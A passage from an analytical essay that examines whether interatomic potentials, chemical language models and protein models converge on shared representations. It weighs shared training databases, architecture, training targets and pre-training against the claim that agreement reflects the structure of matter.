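*Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) argues that a well-designed dataset can affect accuracy on unfamiliar inputs ten times as much as architecture does, which qualifies the claim that architecture dominates on such inputs. The paper tested predictions of cleavage energy, the energy needed to split a crystal and expose two surfaces. Models trained on OMat24 reached an R² above 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An EquiformerV2 model trained on OC20, a catalysis dataset, scored −2.562, so its squared errors added up to more than 3.5 times those of guessing the average. This is probably because OC20 contains surfaces but no bulk crystals, and the calculation needs the energies of both. Architecture could still determine how the embeddings are arranged,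 but that wouldn't make a better architecture the main way to reduce the errors.

### UMA as a control

The two UMA models were trained on OMol25, so they can serve as a control. If the other potentials agree mainly because they lack the same information, UMA should differ from them on these molecules. The paper's text does not discuss where UMA falls on OMol25. Edamadaka and colleagues report the collapse for "almost all" models, which leaves room for an exception. Only 65 of the 561 pairs among the 34 potentials include a UMA model.

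Information imbalance may not reveal such an exception. If one of the two models in the constructed example were replaced by one that arranges all the isomers correctly, the other would still scatter them at random. A nearest neighbour in one model would still rank about 250th in the other, so the imbalance would stay at 0.01 in both directions and would not distinguish the correct model from the one it replaced. Restricting the comparison to the 500 isomers of one formula would raise the imbalance to about 1.

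CKNNA would be more informative, especially because UMA builds on the eSEN architecture and the study includes three eSEN models without molecular training. If architecture matters more than training data on OMol25, UMA should remain close to these models. If molecular training gives UMA information that they lack, its CKNNA scores with them should fall by more than local scores generally fall from OMat24 to OMol25.

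The team ran UMA with its molecular setting on OMol25 and its materials setting on OMat24, so any change between the two datasets may partly come from the setting. Chorna and colleagues found that UMA's embeddings of the same structures differ considerably between settings. Reconstructing the other settings' embeddings from those of the materials setting gave an average error of 0.49, compared with 0.31 between MACE models trained on different datasets. Running UMA on OMol25 with both settings would show how much the setting contributes.

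### Convergence or collapse on QM9

Edamadaka and colleagues also describe QM9 as out-of-distribution, yet they interpret the trend there as convergence. They measured alignment on QM9 with distance correlation, a global score, and take a rise in it as a sign of progress, although they take high global agreement on OMol25 as a sign of missing information. The two interpretations are compatible only if something other than the score distinguishes the two cases.

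One such difference is the slope of the trend between accuracy and alignment. In a collapse, weak models remain highly aligned, so alignment should depend little on accuracy. On QM9, the less accurate potentials were less similar to the best one, which looks more like the failure pattern on familiar crystals. The information imbalance results also seem to fit that pattern better. Models trained on different datasets often encoded unrelated information about QM9, whereas on OMol25 most pairs appeared to encode the same information.

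This makes a simple collapse on QM9 unlikely. But it also contradicts the rule that architecture dominates on unfamiliar inputs, because the models grouped by training data on QM9. Perhaps QM9 is only moderately unfamiliar, since its molecules are small and close to their resting shapes. A forum post, *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reports a comparable difference for image classifiers. The link between alignment and performance persisted on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be unlike the training data, but not on random data. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that models can behave quite differently on different kinds of "out-of-distribution" data.

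Even if the trend on QM9 is real, the models could be converging on an incomplete description of molecules. The best model there, an Orb V3 trained only on crystals, may represent composition and common bonds well but miss subtler features of molecules. Other materials models could then become more similar to it just by making fewer errors about composition and bonds. This would also explain why MACE-OFF, which was trained on molecules, aligns only weakly with Orb. However, MACE-OFF's representation was reconstructed almost perfectly from that of a materials-trained MACE model, which makes this explanation less likely, although that test did not include Orb.

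QM9 contains thousands of molecules with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂, which allow a cleaner test because differences in atom count or composition cannot produce agreement among them. If the more accurate potentials still aligned more closely with the best one on these isomers, after correction for chance, they would have to share information about structure. If the trend disappeared, composition would probably explain the original result. Until someone runs such a test, the QM9 trend looks more like convergence than collapse, but it is weak evidence that the models approach a complete description of molecules.

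### Proteins with few relatives

For a protein language model, the closest equivalent of an unfamiliar molecule is a protein with few known relatives. Zhang and colleagues found that ESM2 predicts structure less well for such proteins, but this doesn't show what happens to alignment. ESMFold and AlphaFold2 probably both got their shortened myoglobin wrong in the same way, which may be a case of shared failure. Both predictors depend on statistics from related proteins, which may explain why they agreed.

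Edamadaka and colleagues do not report separate alignment scores for proteins with many relatives and proteins with few. For proteins with few relatives, neighbour overlap between ESM2 and ProteinMPNN might drop towards chance, as the noise account of Bangachev and colleagues would predict. It might instead stay fairly high because both models' representations reflect a protein's length and amino acid composition. Comparing proteins of similar length and composition would help to show whether the overlap comes from shared information about structure or from these simpler properties.

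## Shared databases as an explanation

The number of relatives a protein has in a database depends on both evolution and which organisms researchers chose to sequence. Two models trained on the same database might therefore arrange proteins alike because they share a skewed sample, regardless of what they have learned about the physics of proteins. Gröger and colleagues mention that earlier work listed the distribution of the training data as a cause of convergence, along with scale and training objective.

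Databases also supply the test inputs, and a model may treat inputs it saw in training differently from new ones. If the test set contains many close relatives, neighbour scores rise even for models with no training data in common.

### Which models share a source

Edamadaka and colleagues list the training data of each model. The table leaves out Geom2Vec and the general language models.

| Models | Entries | Training data |
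|---|---|---|
| ESM2, ESM C | 5 | UniRef50 |
| ESM3, ProstT5 | 4 | UniRef50, Protein Data Bank |
| ESM-IF1, ProteinMPNN | 2 | Protein Data Bank |
| ChemBERTa, ChemGPT | 2 | PubChem |
| MoLFormer | 1 | PubChem, ZINC |
| MACE-MP, some eSEN and EqV2 models | 10 | MPtrj |
| Orb V2, some Orb V3 models | 5 | MPtrj, sAlex |
| Some Orb V3, eSEN and EqV2 models | 9 | OMat24 |
| Some eSEN and EqV2 models | 4 | OMat24, MPtrj, sAlex |
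| UMA | 2 | OMat24, OMol25 and three others |
| MACE-OFF | 3 | SPICE |
| PET-MAD | 1 | MAD and related collections |

UniRef50 groups protein sequences that are at least 50 per cent identical and keeps one representative of each group. ZINC is a catalogue of molecules, most of them for sale. MPtrj holds the intermediate steps of DFT calculations from the Materials Project, and SPICE holds calculations on small organic molecules and protein fragments.

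ChemBERTa, ChemGPT and MoLFormer all learned from PubChem, so their agreement is weak evidence that they found the same structure independently. Among the 34 potentials, 273 of the 561 possible pairs share at least one dataset. OMat24 and sAlex both come from Alexandria, and counting Alexandria as a single source raises the number to 328 pairs, or 58 per cent.

The table understates how much the models' training data overlap. ESM2 and ProteinMPNN have no dataset in common by name, but a protein with a structure in the Protein Data Bank usually also has its sequence in UniProt, the collection behind UniRef50. ESM2 has therefore probably learned from the same protein or a relative of it. MACE-OFF also shares a source with the string models, because many of the small molecules in SPICE came from PubChem. This may partly explain why MACE-OFF is closer to the string models than most other potentials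 are.

### Test proteins from the training database

Edamadaka and colleagues drew their test proteins at random from the Protein Data Bank, the same database that all four structure models in their list were trained on. Developers normally hold back some entries from training, and others were added after the models were trained, but the random sample was not limited to these. Most of the test proteins, or near-duplicates of them, were therefore probably in the structure models' training data.

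Memorisation could especially raise the alignment between sequence and structure models. Many sequences would fit a new backbone, and ProteinMPNN's embedding should reflect that range. For a backbone it has memorised, the embedding could instead indicate the one sequence paired with it in the database. ESM2 receives that same sequence as input, so the two models' embeddings would align because ProteinMPNN had memorised it.

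A simple check would be to split the test entries by whether they entered the database before or after the structure models' training data ended. If alignment were just as high for the newer entries, memorization of individual entries would not explain it. The newer group would have to exclude relatives of older entries, because many new entries are further structures of well-known proteins.

Shared databases are less of a problem for the tests on materials and molecules. The team tested the potentials on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but had no unfamiliar set for proteins. None of the potentials was trained on QM9.

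### How things get into the databases

Public protein databases grew without an overall plan for sampling evolution, as the biology research company Arcadia Science (2024) points out. They reflect what many separate groups wanted to study and could measure. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* reports that the available sequences over-represent model organisms such as mice, proteins related to humans and pathogens, and protein families that are easy to test in the laboratory. According to *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models*, UniProt has twice as many bacterial sequences as eukaryotic ones (those from animals, plants, fungi and their relatives).

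Researchers knew about this problem well before protein language models. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) warns that related species, multiple strains of one species and the non-random choice of species create spurious correlations between positions in a protein. The usual remedy, which the paper describes as only a partial correction, is to give each sequence less weight the more near-copies it has. If 50 strains of a bacterium contribute nearly the same sequence, each counts as 1/50. UniRef50 similarly keeps one sequence per group of similar sequences, but a heavily studied branch of life can still contribute many groups.

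The Protein Data Bank is selective in a different way. Most of its structures come from X-ray crystallography, which requires a protein to form crystals, so flexible and membrane-embedded proteins are harder to include. *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* notes that the database's sequences therefore follow a different distribution from those in UniRef100, a larger relative of UniRef50. The paper combined ProteinMPNN with a sequence model trained on UniRef100, but the combination did not design more stable proteins than ProteinMPNN alone, and the paper suggests that this mismatch is the reason.

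Database bias can produce false agreement between a sequence model and a structure model only if both databases share it. A bias in only one database might push the models apart. Medical interest is a likely shared bias, since it affects which proteins people sequence and which they crystallise.

Chemical databases are selective in similar ways. PubChem collects substances reported by laboratories, companies and other databases, so it favours molecules that people had a reason to make or describe. The Materials Project began largely with crystals that experimenters had already catalogued. Alexandria includes calculations for hypothetical crystals, but many of these are known structure types with other elements substituted in. Models trained on such collections could share a bias towards familiar ring systems or crystal types. However, the evidence that sampling affects what models learn comes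 mainly from proteins.

### Sampling bias inside protein models

*Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024) compared the likelihoods that protein language models assign to proteins from different species. The models systematically gave higher likelihoods to proteins from some species, regardless of the protein, largely because those species have more sequences in popular databases. Valence Labs' summary of the paper reports that species identity explained 26 to 69 per cent of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model, after correcting for protein type.

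The bias can also impair protein design. Ding and Steinhardt found that likelihood can be a poor guide to designing for heat resistance. Valence Labs suggests that raising the likelihood may remove the unusual adaptations of organisms from places such as hot springs.

Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) reports that Ding and Steinhardt found the effect in both ESM2 and ProGen2. Unlike ESM2, ProGen2 was trained to predict the next amino acid. Models with different designs can therefore acquire the same preference from similar data, as the shared-database explanation requires.

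Likelihoods are model outputs, whereas alignment scores compare embeddings. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in the embeddings of several ESM models. Proteins spread out along a dominant direction, which the paper calls nativeness. Well-modelled proteins from cells lie at one end, and shuffled and random sequences lie at the other. Viral proteins, which are under-represented in the training data, fall in between. A protein's position on this axis correlates with how well the model can fill in its hidden residues.

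If two models have such an axis, they will tend to agree on which proteins are close together, partly because of how well the database covers each protein. Coverage is probably not the whole cause, since a random sequence would be hard to predict whatever the training set. Bigot and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate viral proteins from the rest using information beyond prediction difficulty and simple sequence features, so the embeddings contain more than this axis. They examined only ESM models, and it would be useful to know whether ProteinMPNN has a similar axis.

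Embeddings also contain information about species. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (Hallee, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) showed this with datasets for predicting which proteins interact. The interacting pairs almost always come from one species, but researchers usually create the non-interacting pairs by combining proteins at random, so those mostly come from two different species. Embeddings accurately reveal whether two proteins have the same taxonomic origin, so a predictor can appear to recognise interactions when it only recognises that both proteins are, for example, human. Neighbour scores can mislead in the same way if two models both place human proteins near other human proteins.

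Arcadia Science reports a possible parallel in Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model. The model assigned steadily higher likelihoods to older human genes. Older genes have had more time to spread to many species, so the training data probably contain more versions of them. But old genes also tend to change slowly, which would make them easier to predict even if every gene appeared equally often in the data.

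### Relatives in training and test data

Models often do better on a test set when it contains relatives of their training examples. *UDSMProt*, a paper on an early protein language model, reports that measured performance depends strongly on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. A random split puts related proteins in both sets, whereas a split by UniRef50 cluster keeps the closest relatives in the same set.

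In Bhatnagar and colleagues' work on ProGen3, the advantage grows with similarity. They filtered training data at four levels, from lenient to strict, and tested the resulting models on sequences with 30, 50 and 90 per cent similarity to the training data. Arcadia Science reports that the lenient version's loss was lower than the strict version's by 0.076, 0.105 and 0.329 respectively. If the loss is the usual average of −ln p per residue, lenient filtering raised the typical probability of the correct amino acid by about 8 per cent for the most distant sequences and 39 per cent for the closest.

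Arcadia Science also describes a test of ESM2 on heat stability. Researchers split the data first by ordinary clustering and then in a way that avoided overlap between the test proteins and ESM2's original training data. ESM2 consistently performed better with ordinary clustering. Clustering only the labelled data is therefore not enough to prevent this overlap, because the original training data may include relatives of the test proteins.

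Gordon and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one training example had more weight, to find which training sequences raise a given protein's likelihood. The influence followed a power law with a long tail, which they attribute to related sequences. This suggests that a few relatives have a disproportionate effect. Two models that learned from the same few relatives could represent a protein similarly for that reason alone.

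These studies show that database composition affects both outputs and embeddings, which makes shared data a serious candidate for explaining alignment between models. They do not show how much of that alignment comes from shared data, because none of them measured alignment.

### Twenty families of fifty proteins

Relatives in the test set can also raise neighbour scores directly. Arcadia Science illustrates the underlying problem with an example from the biologist Joe Felsenstein. If two ancestors each have 100 identical descendant species, the dataset has 200 rows but effectively only two observations. Real families are less extreme, and across vertebrate protein families the effective number of sequences averaged 41% of the actual number.

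To see what this does to an alignment score, take 1,000 proteins in 20 families of 50. Two models both place the members of a family close together and the families far apart, but each orders the members inside a family at random. With k = 10, each protein's nearest neighbours are a random draw from its 49 relatives. The expected overlap between the models is:

overlap = 10 / 49 ≈ 0.20

The standard correction for chance, shuffling all 1,000 proteins, gives a baseline of 10 / 999, or about 0.01. By that measure the models appear to agree 20 times as often as chance would predict, although all they share is information about which family each protein belongs to. A crude comparison of the letters in two sequences would often reveal whether they belong to the same family.

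Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups. Here, that means that within each family, the second model's 50 embeddings are reassigned among the 50 members. Each haemoglobin is still paired with a haemoglobin, but usually the wrong one. Any agreement based on family alone therefore remains after the shuffle and is included in the baseline, which rises to 10/49.

The table compares these two models with a second pair that also partly agrees on the order within families and has an overlap of 0.35. The last two columns rescale each score so that the baseline becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1.

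| Models | Overlap | After shuffling all proteins | After shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only the family | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Also share some order within families | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Restricted shuffling removes all of the first pair's score and about half of the second pair's. The second pair's remaining score is evidence that the models share finer distinctions among related proteins.

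Applying this to the Protein Data Bank takes care because family sizes vary. A protein with no relatives in the sample can't be swapped with another, so it would keep its correct pairing in the baseline. In a family of six, all five relatives would be among the ten nearest neighbours in both models, which guarantees an overlap of at least 0.5 regardless of how the models order them. Researchers would need to leave out small families or choose a smaller k.

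Family boundaries are also partly arbitrary. Gröger and colleagues mention an alternative by Cui and colleagues (2022), who use regression to remove the effect of similarity among the inputs. For proteins, one could let S(i, j) be the similarity of two sequences and fit each model's table of inner products as:

K(i, j) = a + b · S(i, j) + R(i, j)

Comparing the residuals R of the two models would show whether they agree on more than sequence similarity predicts, without having to define families.

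Work on pictures and text suggests that the distinction between groups and members matters. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) divided captioned pictures into clusters and found that vision and language models agree substantially more on how the cluster centres relate than on the arrangement inside each cluster. *Back into Plato's Cave* describes agreement on broad categories as "expected from overlapping internet data" and treats agreement on fine structure as the real test of convergence.

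For proteins, however, agreement between models on how families relate to one another could be the more interesting result. Restricted shuffling excludes this agreement by design, including any agreement about families with similar folds but unrelated sequences. To measure it, one could average the embeddings of each family, find the three nearest of the other 19 families in each model, and compare the overlap between models with a baseline of 3 / 19, or 0.16. A real test would need hundreds of families, since 20 averages give a very noisy score.

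### Training on separate data

Shuffling corrects for related sequences in the test set but not for a shared training set. If two models learned the same bias about a family from the same sequences, they would agree on its members, and shuffling would not remove that agreement. To rule this out, researchers need models trained on separate data.

In Edamadaka and colleagues' study, the models that aligned best across formats on QM9 were MoLFormer, which learned mostly from organic molecules, and the Orb potentials, which learned only from inorganic materials. Shared training examples can hardly explain this alignment, so it is the study's best evidence against the idea that shared databases alone explain convergence, although composition and common bonds could still explain it.

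The MACE models give a less favourable result. MACE-OFF and MACE-MP also share no training data, and they lie well apart in the team's tree of models. Yet Chorna and colleagues could reconstruct MACE-OFF's embeddings almost perfectly from those of a MACE-MP model. Training on separate data seems to have changed which molecules sit close together in the embeddings more than what information the embeddings contain.

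These pairs also differ in ways other than their data, or cover very different kinds of matter. A controlled experiment would vary only the data. For proteins, researchers could divide all known families into sets A, B and C of similar make-up. They would train a sequence model and a structure model on A, train an otherwise identical structure model on B, and then compare all three on C.

Suppose the sequence model had a neighbour overlap of 0.30 with the structure model trained on A and 0.20 with the one trained on B, and that untrained copies of the networks scored 0.05. Training would have added 0.25 when the data were shared and 0.15 when they were separate, so shared families would account for 40 per cent of the alignment from training. They would explain none of it if the two trained scores were equal, and all of it if the score with B fell to 0.05. The models would also need to predict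 well on C, to rule out agreement through shared gaps.

The choice of what to separate determines which kind of sharing the experiment removes:

| Separate training data by | What the models no longer share | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Protein family | Relatives of the same protein | A bias towards well-studied species |
| Clade (branch of the tree of life) | Species | Families inherited from a common ancestor |
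| Chemistry | Compounds | Elements and the version of DFT |

A division by clade might train one model on bacteria and the other on eukaryotes, then test both on archaea, a third branch of life made up of single-celled organisms. Researchers would have to discard about half of the bacterial sequences to make the training sets equal in size. Because many protein families are older than the split between these branches, both training sets would still contain versions of the same proteins. Dividing by family as well as clade would remove both kinds of overlap but leave less training data.

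A fixed limit on sequence similarity is a poor way to separate protein families. Arcadia Science gives the example of the enzyme COX1. Some closely related animal species differ at over half of its positions, while distantly related plants can have nearly identical versions. When Arcadia Science filtered many families at a range of similarity limits, some shrank quickly and others hardly changed. A limit that removes all the plant relatives could therefore leave animal relatives on both sides of the split. Classifying proteins by fold would be safer, because shape usually changes more slowly than sequence.

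For potentials, researchers would have to give each model different combinations of elements rather than different elements, because a model trained without chlorine cannot be expected to represent it well. In a test on sodium chloride, one potential could learn about sodium from its oxides and about chlorine from potassium salts, while the other learned about sodium from its sulphides and about chlorine from magnesium salts. Both training sets would include sodium and chlorine, but never in the same compound, and the two sets would have no compound in common. If both potentials still placed sodium chloride among the same neighbours, a shared catalogue of crystals could not be the reason.

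## Data, architecture and training target compared

Two potentials trained on entirely different compounds may still be alike because they share an architecture or because both learned to reproduce the same version of DFT. Two comparisons of potentials point to different factors. Edamadaka and colleagues' results point to data. On familiar crystals, their eSEN models trained on OMat24 were closer to EqV2 models trained on the same dataset than to an eSEN model trained on MPtrj.

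The results of Chorna and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more than training data. Reconstruction errors between their four MACE models, which were trained on different datasets, averaged 0.31 with a single map and 0.12 with local maps, far below the errors between architectures. The single map leaves about 10 per cent of the variance unexplained between MACE models, compared with 44 per cent between architectures.

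### What each comparison changes

Replacing OMat24 with MPtrj changes the dataset's size and labels as well as its crystals. OMat24 is about 75 times as large and includes many distorted crystals. *Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute et al., 2025) reports that OMat24's labels use newer pseudopotentials, which are simplified stand-ins for an atom's inner electrons. The test crystals also came from OMat24, so the eSEN model trained on MPtrj probably predicts their energies less accurately. Inaccurate potentials aligned weakly with one another on these crystals, so this model may differ from the others because of its lower accuracy rather than because it learned different chemistry from its data.

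Chorna and colleagues' comparison between architectures has a similar problem, because each of the four architectures was trained on a different collection of data. The MACE comparison varies only the data, and this one varies data and architecture together, so neither includes a pair of models that differ only in architecture. If the unexplained variances were additive, architecture would account for about 34 of the 44 percentage points. But the four collections differ more from one another than the MACE datasets do, so some of those 34 points are probably due to the data.

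Training data also affect the errors of MACE models. Errors averaged 0.25 for the model trained on OMat24 and 0.42 for the one trained on MPtrj. Chorna and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited information in MPtrj.

A more basic problem is that even closely related models trained on the same data can differ this much. Chorna and colleagues compared a MACE model trained on OMat24 with the OMat24 readout of a newer MACE model, which has some extra nonlinear layers and was trained on several datasets at once. Reconstructing each model from the other gave errors of 0.32 and 0.35, slightly above the average between MACE models trained on different datasets. Model size can also matter. Three sizes of an earlier MACE materials model could be reconstructed from one another almost perfectly, but reconstructing the large MACE-OFF model from the two smaller ones gave an average error of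 0.48.

An error of 0.31 is hard to attribute to data because there is no baseline of model copies that differ only in the random choices made during training.

### A crossed design

Researchers could separate the two factors by training every architecture on every dataset. Edamadaka and colleagues' collection already contains a small version of this design, with eSEN and EqV2 each trained separately on OMat24 and MPtrj. All four models have 30 or 31 million parameters. Of the six possible pairs, two share a dataset, two share an architecture, and two share neither. Comparing all six would show whether data still matter more than architecture when the comparison starts from an EqV2 model or a model trained on MPtrj.

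The design also needs copies trained from different random seeds. Suppose that it produced these neighbour overlaps:

| What the two models share | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Data and architecture (different seeds) | 0.70 |
| Data only | 0.50 |
| Architecture only | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Sharing data would add 0.20 and sharing architecture 0.10. Sharing both would add 0.40, so each factor would have a larger effect when the other is also shared. The score for copies of one model, which share both, is also the highest to expect for any two models. If copies scored only 0.50, models that shared only their data would already be as similar as copies, and sharing architecture too would make no further difference. Neither factor would explain the 0.30 between models that share neither. That similarity could come from the training target, the test inputs or the structure of matter.

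Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, ran related controlled experiments on image classifiers, image generators and small language models. In one series, they trained pairs of networks on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples. In another, both networks saw identical images, each with a coloured shape and a digit, but the overlap between their labelling tasks varied. At the lowest overlap, one network named the shape and the other the digit, while at the highest, both named the shape, digit and colour. Similarity, measured with CKA, generally rose with overlap in data and in task, and was highest when both overlapped.

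This is good evidence that each factor can cause similarity, but the tasks in the labelling experiment became more detailed as well as more alike. The number of classes rose from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Finer labels may make a network's embeddings vary in more directions, and that alone can raise CKA. A cleaner test would keep the number of classes at 80 and compare two networks that both name shape and digit with a pair in which one names shape and digit and the other names shape and colour.

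The ranking of the factors may also depend on the test inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of vision models, found that the training objective is crucial to whether similarities measured on one dataset hold on others. Among potentials, data and architecture swapped ranks on the unfamiliar molecules of OMol25. A crossed design should therefore use several test sets, including at least one that is equally unfamiliar to all the models.

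### The same target and the same approximation

Interatomic potentials share an unusually specific training target. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) explains that they approximate the Born–Oppenheimer potential energy surface, which assumes that the electrons have settled around the atomic nuclei. Two accurate potentials must predict similar energies because they approximate the same function, and this may make the arrangement of their embeddings more similar.

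In practice, the potentials learn an approximation to that surface. Edamadaka and colleagues list 30 of their 34 potentials under PBE, a widely used formula for the part of the electrons' interaction that DFT cannot calculate exactly. PBE has systematic errors. For example, it tends to predict crystals that are slightly too large. Potentials with different architectures could therefore become more alike by learning the same errors.

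This idea can be tested with two of Chorna and colleagues' MACE models, which were trained on versions of the MatPES dataset that differ only in the DFT formula, PBE in one and the more elaborate r2SCAN in the other. The errors between these two models were comparable to those between MACE models trained on different datasets. Chorna and colleagues conclude that changing the formula produces significantly different embeddings.

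If that is right, PBE accounts for part of the similarity among the 30 PBE models. But retraining the same network with a new random seed might produce a similar error, and the study did not measure this. The DFT formula could therefore have a strong effect or hardly any. Training two more MACE models, one for each formula but with new seeds, would settle much of this question.

A larger change of target gives clearer results. PET-MAD learned energies and forces, while a nearly identical network, PET-MAD-DOS, learned the electronic density of states from the same dataset. This is the number of states available to electrons at each energy, which helps determine, for instance, whether a material conducts electricity.

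| Embeddings used | Embeddings reconstructed | Global error | Local error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET-MAD (energies and forces) | PET-MAD-DOS (density of states) | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| PET-MAD-DOS (density of states) | PET-MAD (energies and forces) | 0.56 | 0.28 |

These errors are close to the averages between different architectures, even though the two networks share their data and almost all of their design. The training target can evidently matter about as much as architecture and data together. These errors are also well above the 0.31 measured between MACE models, so random variation is a less likely explanation. However, PET may vary more between seeds than MACE.

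The difference between the two directions fits the physics, because the density of states contains more information than the energy, so a network that predicts it has to keep more detail. Even so, the density-of-states model could not fully reconstruct the energy model's embeddings, so each model keeps information about the same materials that the other lacks. Agreement among potentials may therefore reflect what a network needs to predict energies and forces more than it reflects materials in general.

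### Likeness inherited from pre-training

Models can also resemble each other because they started from the same weights. Chorna and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of PET-MAD, for example, kept nearly all of the original embeddings' content. The team also trained a PET model from random weights, using the same architecture, lithium thiophosphate data and training target as the fine-tuned models. Its embeddings differed more from the fine-tuned models' embeddings than those did from one another.

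The new model had a lower typical energy error than the fine-tuned models (4.2 meV per atom, compared with 6.2 to 8.7) and only slightly higher force errors. Several arrangements of the embeddings can therefore give similar accuracy, and the starting weights influence which one a network reaches. Chorna and colleagues describe the errors as moderate and the two solutions as distinct but nearby, so this is not evidence of radically different representations.

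Fine-tuning may also have left the embeddings unchanged because they needed little correction. Before fine-tuning, PET-MAD's average energy error was 208 meV per atom and its root-mean-square error was 210. Root-mean-square error gives more weight to large errors, so the two values are this close only if the error was about the same size for every structure. Most of it was probably a constant offset between two versions of DFT, which a readout can remove without changing the embeddings.

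Larger datasets may overwrite more of the original representation. Chorna and colleagues compared five PET models, four of which were first trained on OMat24. Three of those four were slightly easier to reconstruct than the others, a difference Chorna and colleagues attribute to their shared starting point. The fourth, which was then trained on sAlex and MPtrj, was among the hardest to reconstruct. A shared starting point therefore does not guarantee lasting similarity, but anyone counting independent models should still treat a pre-trained potential and its fine-tuned versions as one family.

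### Rotational symmetry

The Orb V3 models have to learn that rotating a molecule does not change its energy. Their conservative versions do so with the help of equigrad, a penalty that Rhodes and colleagues introduced. During training, the program applies a rotation R to the atoms' positions before predicting the energy E:

R = exp(G − Gᵀ)

At G = 0, R leaves the atoms where they are. The program calculates ∂E/∂G at G = 0, which is how fast E would change if the rotation began, and adds the square of this rate to the training loss. A model with built-in symmetry always has a penalty of 0. In Rhodes and colleagues' tests, equigrad made the predicted energies about five times less sensitive to rotation.

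Edamadaka and colleagues credit the equigrad penalty for the conservative Orb models' strong alignment with MACE and EqV2 on QM9, because the direct Orb models, which lack it, aligned only weakly. Rotational symmetry could well have this effect. A network without it may place two molecules close together partly because they point the same way. Two networks that ignore orientation avoid this source of disagreement, regardless of what chemistry they have learned.

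However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two types of model also obtain their forces in different ways, which alone could change the embeddings. Rhodes and colleagues trained an Orb V3 model with the ordinary loss as a control for equigrad. Researchers could measure the effect of the penalty alone by embedding QM9 with a conservative model of this kind.

Rhodes and colleagues trained two of the five direct models on the predictions of a conservative Orb model, because direct models overfitted to the original forces in MPtrj and Alexandria. These two models were therefore trained to match the outputs of a model from the group that aligns well with MACE. If they align as weakly as the direct models do on average, matching another model's outputs is not enough to reproduce its embeddings.

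### Networks before training

Architecture can make networks' representations similar even before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with randomly initialised networks. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap (k = 5) was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

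The high CKA is partly due to embedding width. These models have embeddings of a few thousand entries, and with 800 inputs, independent random embeddings of 3,000 entries would score about 0.79. Width cannot explain the neighbour overlap, which would be only 0.006 by chance. The untrained networks must have responded to the same features of the input, probably the wording and length of the problems. Sieben and Zimmermann found something similar in chemistry, where an untrained network roughly preserved the token counts of SMILES strings.

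Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture and that training drives models apart. The divergence is mainly in the later layers. They report a CKA of 0.875 for the layers before a model's correctness becomes detectable, about the same as for untrained networks, and 0.274 for the layers after that point.

The first claim does not follow from the averages alone, because trained and untrained networks may share neighbours for different reasons. Untrained networks might place two problems close together because they use the same words, while trained networks might do so because the problems require the same knowledge. Training would then have replaced one kind of agreement with another, and all the agreement between trained networks could be learned, even though their score is lower.

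For potentials, untrained copies would be a much stricter baseline than the random embeddings that Edamadaka and colleagues used. An untrained MACE or eSEN network still takes the elements and distances in a crystal as input, so two such networks might agree on many neighbours from composition alone. Li and Walsh included an untrained MACE model, but only as a control for the order of the elements, not for agreement between architectures.

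Checking which neighbours the networks share would also help show how much of their agreement depends on training. Suppose two trained potentials agree on 15 of a crystal's 25 nearest neighbours, and their untrained copies agree on 8. Training could account for all 15 if none of those 8 are among them, but as few as 7 may depend on training if all 8 are.

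## Does convergence show the structure of reality?

Suppose that two models still organise substances alike after researchers have given them different training data, architectures and targets. On the Platonic reading, the remaining likeness comes from matter itself. The argument for this reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Separately built models organise molecules, materials and proteins in similar ways.
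2. No common cause in how people built the models is enough to explain the likeness.
3. The structure of matter explains it best.
4. So the models represent the structure of matter.

Huh and colleagues come close to this argument when they relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that models organise matter alike. Accurate potentials align closely on familiar crystals, and string and coordinate models align modestly on small molecules. Sequence and structure models align more strongly on proteins, though joint training may explain some of this. Much of the agreement is about which inputs are neighbours, and embeddings of single atoms differ considerably between potentials. Even if the rest of the argument were sound, it would show only that models represent some of the groupings in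 matter.

### Agreement between models as evidence

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins defended trusting a result when different simplified models all produce it. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes his motto, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt developed this idea, known as robustness, and required the models to be independent. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is a non-empirical kind of confirmation, which works only in unusual circumstances. According to Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023), critics mainly attack the independence condition and argue that apparent robustness is worthless as evidence.

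Neural networks learn from data, so their agreement is not wholly non-empirical. But they may not be independent, and a small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that ten models all place two compounds close together. Each would do so with probability 0.8 if the compounds were really alike and 0.4 if they were not. One model's result then doubles the odds that they are alike, and ten independent results multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Now add a 10 per cent chance that a shared source makes all ten models place the compounds together regardless of the facts:

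P(all ten agree, if alike) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.197

P(all ten agree, if not alike) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

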